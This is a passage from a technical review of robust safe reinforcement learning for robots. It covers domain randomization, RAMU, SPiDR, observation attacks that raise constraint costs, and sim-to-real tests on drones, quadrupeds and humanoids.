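The return-robust policies of Mankowitz and colleagues still had a constraint under the nominal dynamics. Sun and colleagues later compared their robust constrained method with a robust method that had no constraint at all and with a constrained method that assumed nominal dynamics. They used three problems with few enough states to list in a table. In a gambling problem and on a slippery frozen lake, only the robust constrained method kept the limit. In the third problem, a chain of states, all three methods kept it, so the limit was too easy to meet to distinguish them.

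Sun and colleagues compared their method with two ordinary constrained methods on a simulated robot that gathers objects, disturbing its surroundings with random noise. The robust policy met its limit and earned much more return than the other two. The experiment did not include a method trained for robust return without a constraint, so it shows the value of robust training but not which part of that training kept the policy within its limit.

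Ma and colleagues compared three robust methods on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, with a limit on the energy of its inputs. The method without the constraint had the highest return but exceeded the limit. Its reward already subtracted a tenth of the squared inputs at each step, but this penalty was too small to keep the policy within the limit. Of the two methods with the constraint, the one that avoids a multiplier had the higher return.

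Their other test with continuous motion used Mountain Car, in which a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The speed limit was 0.06, and gravity rose from 0.0025 to 0.003. A constrained policy and a robust constrained policy both reached the goal under normal gravity. Under the stronger gravity, which speeds the car up more on its way down, the robust policy had a much lower constraint cost. The test isolates the effect of a 20 per cent increase in gravity, but doesn't show how the policies handle larger changes or changes to other parts of the dynamics.

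### Robust training from one simulated robot

The training method of Mankowitz and colleagues needs a simulator that can calculate the same step under several dynamics. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a method that could learn from a single robot. Theirs is RAMU, which Wan and colleagues later used as a comparison for Fuz-RL. It takes each recorded step from state $s$ to state $s'$ and invents alternatives,

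$$\tilde s'=s+(s'-s)(1+x),$$

with a random $x$ between −0.2 and 0.2 for each coordinate of the state. If a cart moved 2 cm, the alternatives have it moving between 1.6 and 2.4 cm.

The learner draws five alternatives, estimates the return and constraint cost from each, and sorts the estimates from worst to best. It then takes a weighted average with the weights

$$w_i=g\!\left(\tfrac{i}{5}\right)-g\!\left(\tfrac{i-1}{5}\right),\qquad g(u)=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(u)+0.75\big),$$

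where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The worst estimate gets a weight of 0.46, and the others get 0.23, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.06. If the five estimates of constraint cost are 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the learner works with about 6.3, between their average of 4 and their maximum of 10. Queeney and Benosman prove that this weighting is equivalent to a worst case over a set of distributions of the dynamics, so the robustness is real but extends only to dynamics that the random alternatives cover.

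The RAMU experiments used five tasks from the Real-World RL suite and allowed a policy to violate the constraint in at most 100 of 1,000 steps. The pole's length varied by up to 25 per cent in either direction, the walker's torso length by up to two thirds, and the density of the four-legged robot's torso by up to half. The table shows the share of tests in which a policy met the limit, along with its return and constraint cost relative to an ordinary constrained method.

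| Training method | Tests within the limit | Return | Constraint cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary constrained learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RAMU | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| RAMU with equal weights | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Domain randomization, same parameter as in the test | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomization, different parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Adversary that raises constraint cost | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

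All the methods in the table include the constraint. Constrained training on the nominal robot alone transferred poorly, as in the experiment of Mankowitz and colleagues. Robust training lowered the constraint cost without lowering the average return. Domain randomization had the highest return, but its constraint cost was about 40 per cent higher than RAMU's.

For the fifth row of results, Queeney and Benosman used domain randomization but varied different parameters in training and testing. They trained policies on varied pole masses and tested them on varied pole lengths. For the other robots, they varied the friction in training and the torso in testing. These policies were within the limit only slightly more often than policies trained on one robot. When the training and test parameters matched, the training values covered the middle half of the test range, so part of domain randomization's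 success there came from knowing in advance what would change.

RAMU needs no such knowledge, but it is not reliably better than ordinary constrained learning. In quadrotor tests by Wan and colleagues, the ordinary method CUP broke its limits less often than RAMU when the dynamics changed. The adversary was most effective on the four-legged robot and less effective on the cart-pole, and it reduced the return on the two running tasks. During training, it took control of 5 per cent of the robot's inputs to cause violations, which would be dangerous on a physical robot.

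### Errors in the measured state

A robot can also violate its limits when the robot itself is unchanged but its sensors are slightly wrong. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, trained policies with the multiplier controller of Stooke and colleagues on a car, a drone and a four-legged ant. In the Run tasks, the robot earned reward for speed but had to obey a speed limit and stay between two boundaries. In the Circle tasks, it earned reward for circling but had to stay in a zone narrower than the circle.

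An adversary then altered each measured value by at most 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other robots. Most earlier attacks on learned policies were designed to reduce the return. Liu and colleagues instead built one adversary that maximises the constraint cost and another that maximises the return. The table shows the results for the adversary that maximises the return.

| Task | Return without errors | Return with errors | Constraint cost without errors | Constraint cost with errors |
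|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Run | 561 | 625 | 0.2 | 184 |
| Drone, Run | 346 | 359 | 0 | 79 |
| Ant, Run | 703 | 714 | 1.3 | 121 |
| Car, Circle | 447 | 296 | 1.3 | 89 |
| Drone, Circle | 707 | 122 | 4.6 | 20 |
| Ant, Circle | 187 | 232 | 4.5 | 81 |

In four of the six tasks, the return rose while the constraint cost went from near zero to dozens of violations or more. A robustness test that measured only return would have shown an improvement in these tasks.

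The best policy within the threshold has, by definition, the highest return of all policies within it, so any policy with a higher return must exceed the threshold. If false measurements make the robot earn a higher return than this best policy, they also make it exceed the threshold. By contrast, an attack designed for ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the return but often caused few violations, possibly because a robot that performs badly also stays away from the boundary.

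Training methods that protected the return also did not always protect the constraint. One existing method makes a policy respond smoothly to small errors, which protects the return in ordinary tasks. For the running ant, it kept the return at 724 under the adversary that maximises return, but the constraint cost was 123, no better than without the method. For the running car, it reduced the cost from 184 to 12. Liu and colleagues got lower costs by training against their own adversaries. Training against the adversary that maximises constraint cost reduced the running car's cost under attack to almost zero, but also reduced its return without errors from 561 to 506. For the circling car, the cost under the return-maximising attack fell from 89 to 9, but the return without errors fell from 447 to 270.

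These adversaries use the policy's own value estimates to choose the most damaging error at every step. Ordinary sensor noise is not targeted this way, and random errors of the same size generally caused fewer violations, so the results show how much harm small errors can do rather than how much they usually do. *TCRL* (2026) extends this work to errors that are linked from one step to the next, as with a drifting sensor. Policies trained with its method also withstood errors that were not linked.

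### Violation counts in 2026

*CORE-RL* (2026) multiplies a robot's mass and friction each by 0.75, 1 or 1.25 and runs 10,000 episodes for each of the nine combinations. It counts an episode as a safety failure if its constraint cost exceeds 100, and counts task failures separately. A policy passes only if the upper confidence bound on its share of failed episodes is at most 5 per cent.

On a simulated car with three quarters of its normal mass and friction, plain PPO failed the task in 0.02 per cent of episodes and exceeded the safety budget in 19.3 per cent. The upper bound on its overall failure rate was 20.3 per cent, far too high to pass. With 10,000 episodes, the margin for chance is only about one percentage point. Queeney and Benosman ran ten episodes for each policy and setting, which is enough to compare averages over many settings but not to certify a policy in any one of them.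 PPO ignores the constraint cost, so its safety failures are not surprising, but a test of the task alone would have missed them.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used HalfCheetah, as well as the cart-pole, to test their limit on the peak cost of a run. All the methods stayed within the limit during training. Under disturbed dynamics, the robust policy stayed within it and had the highest return. However, this policy had trained under stronger disturbances (size 2.0) than those in the test (size 1.5).

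Outside robotics, *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* tests whether a shield can repair constrained policies after training. The shield blocks unsafe control inputs, much as a safety filter does. It improved clinical safety measures for simulated diabetes patients whose physiology differed from that in training, without retraining the policy. According to the paper, the formal guarantees of shields often assume fixed dynamics, so good results on patients with different physiology do not come with a proof of safety.

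### The chosen changes and the simulator

The experiments consistently show that a constraint met on the nominal robot can fail on a changed one, and that protecting the return is not enough to prevent this. They are much less consistent on how much a robust constraint helps. Mankowitz and colleagues and Queeney and Benosman both changed the torso length of the same walker, but one group tested lengths from 0.42 to 0.57 and the other from 0.1 to 0.5. The groups also set different limits and scored them differently, so an overshoot of 0.10 in one experiment cannot be compared directly with an 80 per cent pass rate in the other.

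The strictness of the limit also affects the result. For each constraint, Queeney and Benosman chose the strictest version at which an ordinary constrained policy could still earn about as much return as an unconstrained one. Where no version allowed this, they chose the one that came closest. This leaves a robust policy room to improve safety without giving up much return. A stricter limit might have forced it to give up more, and a looser one might have let every policy pass, as on the chain of states.

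Held-out values can only test variations that the simulator can represent. A tester can lengthen a shin to nearly five times its normal length, but the simulated shin remains rigid. If a physical leg bends, has play in its joints, or slips in a way the contact model omits, there may be no setting of shin length or friction that reproduces the effect. Wide parameter ranges can still help, because a policy that leaves a larger margin may survive unmodelled errors. Testing in a simulator with the same omissions as in training cannot measure how often that happens.

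Violations in simulation also do no physical damage. A simulated walker that moves a joint too fast only loses a point on the constraint score, and the joint works as before at the next step. On a physical walker, the first violation may damage a gearbox, and the policy must then stay within its limits on a damaged robot.

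## Tests on physical robots

A physical robot's dynamics never exactly match the nominal model. Its joints have play, its battery weakens and its motors respond slightly late, so any hardware test of constraint satisfaction is also a test of robustness. This makes the results more relevant to real use, but harder to interpret.

If the braking robot hits a real wall, its policy may have exceeded the constraint threshold in simulation too, which would point to poor constrained training. Or the policy may have stopped in time in every simulated run, but the real floor had less grip. Both problems may also occur together, and a single collision looks the same in every case. To find the cause, a tester needs the policy's constraint cost in simulation and enough trials on the robot to average out chance. Measuring how far the real dynamics differ from the simulated ones also helps.

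*High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) describes such a measurement for Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. The method compares data from the robot and the simulator, then adjusts unknown simulator parameters to bring the two closer. With policies trained this way, Spot ran at over 5.2 m/s, more than three times the top speed of its default controller.

Randomizing the parameters doesn't replace an accurate model. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) reports that researchers in 2018 could not transfer a walking policy to a real quadruped by randomizing the dynamics alone. They first had to improve the model of its motors, and then randomized only what remained uncertain.

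### Joint limits in ROBEL

An early benchmark that counted violations on hardware came from Ahn, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *ROBEL*. It has two low-cost robots, a three-fingered hand with nine joints and a four-legged walker with twelve. Separate counters record when joints approach their position limits, move too fast or draw too much current. The position counter is

$$s_{\text{position}}=\sum_{i}\Big(\mathbf 1\big[|\theta_i-\beta_i^{\text{lower}}|<\epsilon\big]+\mathbf 1\big[|\theta_i-\beta_i^{\text{upper}}|<\epsilon\big]\Big),$$

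where $\theta_i$ is the angle of joint $i$ and the two $\beta_i$ are the ends of its range. It therefore counts joints that come within $\epsilon$ of a limit, even if they never cross it.

In one task, the hand has to keep an object turning at a constant speed. Two learning algorithms solved the task, but with what Ahn and colleagues call "significant safety violations". The policies were trained on the physical robot, so a gap between simulation and reality cannot explain the violations. The reward is a more likely cause. It subtracted the joint speeds but added 60 points at every step when the object was within 0.1 radians of its target.

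The researchers also ran policies on a copy of the hand that another laboratory had built 60 miles away. This tested robustness, but they reported only how close the object came to its target, not how often the second hand violated its limits.

Hardware wears out as well. Over twelve months, the two sites bought about 190 motors and broke 29, some of them during the robots' development.

### The 2022 drone competition

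The Safe Robot Learning Competition, held at the robotics conference IROS in 2022, combined constraints with changes to the dynamics. Entrants used safe-control-gym to develop a controller for a palm-sized quadrotor, which had to fly through a series of gates without hitting anything or leaving the arena (Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues, 2023, *A Remote Sim2real Aerial Competition*).

| Level | Mass and inertia | Gates and obstacles | New values in each episode |
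|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nominal | Fixed | No |
| 1 | Randomized | Fixed | No |
| 2 | Randomized | Randomized | No |
| 3 | Randomized | Randomized | Yes |
| Real flight | Those of the real drone | Randomized | No |

The constraints applied at every level. A flight counted as successful only if it had no collisions and no constraint violations, and the judges then ranked the successful flights by time. The order of the levels also helps to identify why a controller fails. For example, if it passes level 0 but fails level 1, the likely cause is the change in mass and inertia, because the course is the same.

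Team H² from Singapore won with 150 points, ahead of Ekuflie from Argentina with 115 and a team from the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) with 85. None of the three used reinforcement learning to control the drone. H² planned smooth curves through the gates and slowed the drone when it fell behind. Ekuflie used a form of model predictive control. The USTC team planned a path and used a small neural network to estimate the drone's mass in the first few seconds of flight. One participant complained that the scoring penalised time spent learning, and another that the drone's built-in controller left little for a learning method to correct. The competition therefore shows how to test both requirements together, but provides little evidence of how well reinforcement learning meets them.

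Stricter levels made the teams more cautious. The USTC team lowered its maximum planned speed from 4 m/s at level 0 to 2 m/s at level 3. Ekuflie ran its controller 100 times in simulation at level 3 and found collisions in 2 per cent of runs and constraint violations in 4 per cent. Most of these violations occurred because the drone started too close to the edge of the arena. Kushwaha and Biron later found similar faulty starting states in the same suite.

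The organisers then flew each finalist's controller ten times on the real drone. Teetaert and colleagues conclude that safety transferred well, but they report position errors and points, not counts of collisions or violations. Ekuflie's drone took about 21 seconds to finish, compared with 10 to 11.5 seconds in simulation. Its controller probably switched to a slower backup because it could not complete its calculations in time. The simulator had no time limit for these calculations, so delays did not affect the simulated drone. Neither the constraint method nor a wrong estimate of the drone's mass would explain the slowdown.

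*Advancing Reproducibility, Benchmarks, and Education with Remote Sim2real* (Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) later added results from flights in a student course. All eight teams completed the course. In repeated flights of five teams' solutions, the real drone was on average about 9 cm from its simulated path, and the largest error in each flight averaged about 31 cm. A 20 cm gap around an obstacle would cover the average error but not the average largest error. Some fast trajectories that had succeeded in simulation crashed in real flight.

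### How randomized training can understate constraint cost

A team at ETH Zurich and other universities developed a method for keeping a robot within its limits on its first real run, after training only in simulation. The method is SPiDR, which Chen and colleagues also tested on a simulated drawer task. It starts from domain randomization with a constraint:

$$E_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[J_C(\pi,P_\xi)\big]\le d .$$

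Here $\xi$ denotes the randomized parameters, such as mass and friction, and $\mu$ the distribution the trainer draws them from. As with the rare slippery floors, the policy can exceed the threshold on some simulated versions and still meet it on average. The real dynamics $P^*$ may also be worse than every simulated version.

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the second problem with a robot that makes one choice and then stays forever in one of two states. The harmless state earns nothing, while the risky state gives a reward of 1 and a constraint cost of 1 per step. Suppose that in every simulated version, input A leads to the risky state with probability 0.55 and input B with probability 0.50. On the real robot, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.55. At a discount of 0.9, the expected constraint cost is nine times the probability of entering the risky state.

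| Input | Constraint cost in simulation | Constraint cost on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.95 | 5.40 |
| B | 4.50 | 4.95 |

If the threshold is 4.95, training selects input A, because it yields more reward and just meets the limit in simulation. On the real robot, A exceeds the limit and only B meets it. Changing how often each simulated version appears in training makes no difference, because all the versions have the same error.

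The paper then derives an upper bound on the real constraint cost:

$$J_C(\pi,P^*)\le E_{\xi}\big[J_C(\pi,P_\xi)\big]+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,E_{\xi}\,E_{(s,u)}\big[D(P_\xi,P^*)(s,u)\big].$$

The first term is the cost in randomized simulation. In the second, $D$ is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next states, roughly how far the simulated states would have to move to match the real ones. The average is over the states and inputs the policy encounters in simulation, with earlier steps counting more. $L$ is the most the expected future constraint cost can change when the state changes by one unit.

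A simulation error therefore matters more if the policy encounters it often and if a small change of state greatly affects later violations. In the example with inputs A and B, the second term is 0.45, which is the amount by which the simulation understated the cost of A.

### A penalty where simulations disagree

A designer cannot calculate $D$ without data from the real robot. SPiDR instead estimates where the simulator is unreliable by comparing its randomized versions with each other. At each training step, it applies the same input from the same state in $n$ versions and adds up the variances of the resulting next states. If $s_{i,j}$ is component $j$ of the next state in version $i$, this sum is

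$$v(s,u)=\sum_j \operatorname{Var}(s_{1,j},\dots,s_{n,j}),$$

and the learner trains with the constraint cost

$$\tilde c(s,u)=c(s,u)+\lambda\,v(s,u).$$

Here $\lambda$ is a fixed weight that sets how cautious the policy should be, not a Lagrange multiplier. The rest of the training can stay the same, because any constrained learning algorithm can use the new cost.

Suppose the braking robot is trained on three simulated floors that allow decelerations of up to 3, 3.5 and 4 m/s². If it brakes as hard as it can from 2 m/s, its speeds after 0.1 seconds are 1.7, 1.65 and 1.6 m/s, and it is penalized for the differences. If it brakes at only 3 m/s², its speed is 1.7 m/s on every floor and the penalty is zero. The penalty therefore favors braking earlier and more gently, which also works on the slipperiest of the three floors.

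The penalty depends on the state, whereas a lower threshold would make the robot more cautious throughout the task, even in states where the simulations agree. In a simulated cart-pole, the disagreement was greatest when the pole was nearly upright and the push was strong.

### What the guarantee assumes

As and colleagues prove that a policy that meets the threshold with a large enough penalty also meets it on the real robot. The proof requires that the penalty is at least as large as the worst mismatch term for every state and input, that the penalised problem has a solution, and that the expected future constraint cost changes smoothly with the state. The last condition can fail for a collision. If the braking robot moves without noise, a millimetre less room can turn a safe stop into a collision, so the future cost jumps from 0 to 1.

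A second theorem connects the disagreement $v$ to the real mismatch. It assumes that the real dynamics are close to the average of the simulated ones, that the states are bounded, and that the simulated next states always vary by some minimum amount. With high probability, the worst mismatch is then at most

$$C_1 v(s,u)+C_2\varepsilon+\sqrt{C_3/n}+C_4/n,$$

where $\varepsilon$ limits how far the real and simulated dynamics may be from that average. Using more simulated versions shrinks the last two terms but not $C_2\varepsilon$. If every simulated version omits the same effect, such as a slipping tyre, they may agree closely and all be wrong. The proof also treats the number of states as finite, and the bound grows with that number. For a real robot with continuous states, it justifies the design of the penalty but doesn't give a margin that an engineer could use.

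The theory does not determine the weight $\lambda$ in practice. The researchers recommend starting on the real robot with a large weight and reducing it until the measured constraint cost is close to the threshold. The first run can be safe if the initial weight is large enough, but the theorem provides no protection if the weight is too small. Finding a less cautious policy then takes more trials on the robot.

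### Six simulated transfer tests

The researchers first moved policies from one simulation to another. In five of the six tasks, the second simulation changed parameters that had stayed fixed during training. In the sixth, it used a more detailed model of the robot.

| Task | Varied in training | New in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | Motor gear | Pole length |
| Two-legged walker | Motor gear | Torso length |
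| Four-legged runner | Two sets of motor gears | Torso density, friction, a third set of gears |
| Humanoid walking | Hip motor gears | Friction, knee motor gears |
| Safety Gym navigation | Motor gears | Damping, mass |
| Race car | Parameters of a simple car model | Tyre forces and detailed motor dynamics |

SPiDR met the constraint in all six tasks, averaged over five training runs. Training on the nominal dynamics failed in all six, and so did ordinary domain randomization. This agrees with Queeney and Benosman's finding that randomizing one parameter gives little protection against changes in another. Their method, RAMU, performed about as well as SPiDR in the first four tasks, but only SPiDR met the constraint on the race car.

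As and colleagues widened the range of the race car's throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but domain randomization still violated the constraint because no throttle setting adds the missing tyre forces. Wide ranges can also harm training. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) notes that they may include situations that no policy can solve.

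With eight or more simulated versions per comparison, SPiDR stayed within the limit in all three tasks where the researchers varied this number. Training with up to 32 versions took only slightly longer than ordinary domain randomization.

### A race car and a four-legged robot

The researchers then tested the policies on a remote-controlled car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. The car had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles or leaving the arena. The cost of a collision was the car's kinetic energy, so doubling the speed quadrupled the cost. The Go1 had to follow walking commands and incurred a cost of 1 at each step on which any joint was in the outer quarter of its range. Joints can enter this outer quarter without immediate damage because it is still within their mechanical limits.

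The tests consisted of five trials on the car and ten with each Go1 policy, using the same commands for every Go1 policy. On both robots, policies trained with domain randomization met the constraint in simulation but greatly exceeded it in reality, while those trained with SPiDR met it in both. Repeating the Go1 test with PPO instead of SAC gave the same pattern. The change in dynamics probably caused the violations, since the same policies had met the constraint in simulation.

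In another test on the car, the researchers used ordinary domain randomization with a lower threshold in simulation, first 7.5 and then 0. Violations on the real car decreased but remained above the limit. With a threshold of 0, the learning algorithm had not found a policy that met the constraint even in simulation, so the change in dynamics was at most part of the problem.

The extra caution did not reduce the return much. The car got a higher return with SPiDR, because the faster policies from domain randomization often overshot the goal. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of return when they moved to the real robot. RAMU followed the commands in only 12 per cent of its Go1 trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed all of its trials without falling. However, As and colleagues trained RAMU on a single nominal simulation, as in its original version. They suspect that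 the lack of domain randomization caused the falls, but they did not test RAMU with domain randomization.

These are small samples. If a policy completes ten trials without a fall, its true fall rate could still be as high as 26 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The tests also didn't vary the real robots' payload or the floor in a controlled way. They show that the policies coped with one car and one Go1, but they don't measure how much further the dynamics could change before the policies failed.

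### A filter used only in training

SPiDR changes the constraint cost. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) instead use a safety filter during training and remove it before the robot operates on its own. They wanted the policy itself to learn the safe behaviour because a filter on a humanoid would have to work with noisy measurements and limited computing time.

For an obstacle, the barrier function $h$ is the remaining gap between it and the robot. The policy proposes a velocity $v$, and $v_{\text{safe}}$ is the velocity after filtering. The reward includes the extra term

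$$r_{\text{cbf}}=\min\big(\nabla h^{\top}v+\alpha h,\,0\big)+\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert v-v_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)-1 .$$

If the gap is 0.5 m, $\alpha$ is 2 per second and $\sigma$ is 0.5 m/s, the robot may approach at no more than 1 m/s. If the policy proposes 1.5 m/s, the filter reduces the speed to 1 m/s. The policy then learns from the safe motion and from a penalty of about 1.13 for the unsafe proposal.

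Yang and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated point robot in 1,000 random layouts. A run succeeded if the robot reached its goal without a collision, so the score combines task completion and constraint satisfaction.

| Used in training | Success with a filter in the test | Success without a filter in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and extra reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Extra reward only | Not tested | 91.9% |
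| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

A policy that had always relied on a filter did worse without it than a policy that had never had one. The extra reward prevented most of this loss, but removing the filter still raised the failure rate from 1.0 to 7.3 per cent. The researchers also added random noise to the dynamics, scaled to 20 per cent of the maximum speed. With this noise and no filter, policies trained with both the filter and the extra reward succeeded 91.7 per cent of the time, compared with 87.6 per cent for those trained with the reward alone. The noise was also present in training, so this did not test the policies on an unseen perturbation.

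The hardware tests used a Unitree G1 humanoid without a filter. The robot avoided obstacles even when an operator's commands would have led to a collision. Without any view of the terrain, it climbed wooden stairs with 14 cm steps and two kinds of outdoor stairs. On indoor stairs with 30 cm steps, a policy trained without the barrier terms caught its feet and stumbled, while the new policy climbed up and down.

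The hardware trials show that the policy can work on a real humanoid, but not how often it fails, because the paper gives neither the number of trials nor a violation rate. The stairs varied in height, depth and roughness, but the robot's mass and motors did not vary in a controlled way. The theory does not fully apply to the deployed robot, because it concerns the filter, which that robot no longer has, and treats the robot as a point that moves at exactly the chosen velocity.

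### Developers' accounts of walking robots

Companies' public accounts of walking policies focus on robustness. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a policy trained in simulation on thousands of humanoids with different physical properties, which encountered varied terrain, slips and shoves. The company ran the same network on ten real robots without adjusting it for each one. It describes the policy as robust to differences between robots, changes in floor friction and pushes, but doesn't report the number of trials, falls or constraint violations. Figure acknowledges that training in simulation guarantees success only on the simulated robots.

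Boston Dynamics tests more systematically. According to its *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning*, a fleet of Spot robots runs day and night for a total of more than 2,000 hours a week, about as much as twelve robots running nonstop. Engineers review the logs and recreate falls in simulation to use as training or test cases. This turns hardware failures into new tests of robustness, but only if the simulator can reproduce them. A fall caused by something the simulator omits would instead be good evidence of a gap between simulation and reality.

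Such gaps are common in the company's more acrobatic work. Popular Science's *Watch Spot the robot dog nail a triple backflip* quotes an engineer as saying that a behaviour that works in simulation "never works the first time" on the robot. The engineers use Spot's camera data to find the cause, then correct the software and try again.

### Laboratory trials in 2026

Recent laboratory work also tends to report task performance on real robots. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) compares several methods in 4,096 randomized simulations and on a real robot. Some methods did well in simulation but did not transfer reliably to the real robot. Other policies succeeded more often in reality than in simulation, because the randomized simulations were harder than the real task. The "support constraint" limits how the policy may change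 during training and is not a physical limit on the robot. The hardware results cover success rates and completion times, so they do not show whether the robot stayed within physical limits.

Another option is to continue training on the real robot, where the policy can learn from the true dynamics but constraint violations can cause damage. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on a method already used to fine-tune policies on an air hockey robot. The new version changes only the inputs that would move the robot towards a limit. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) starts with cautious policies trained by SPiDR, then lets them learn under the new dynamics. In simulated transfer tests, the policies improved to nearly the best possible return without violating the constraint while they learned.
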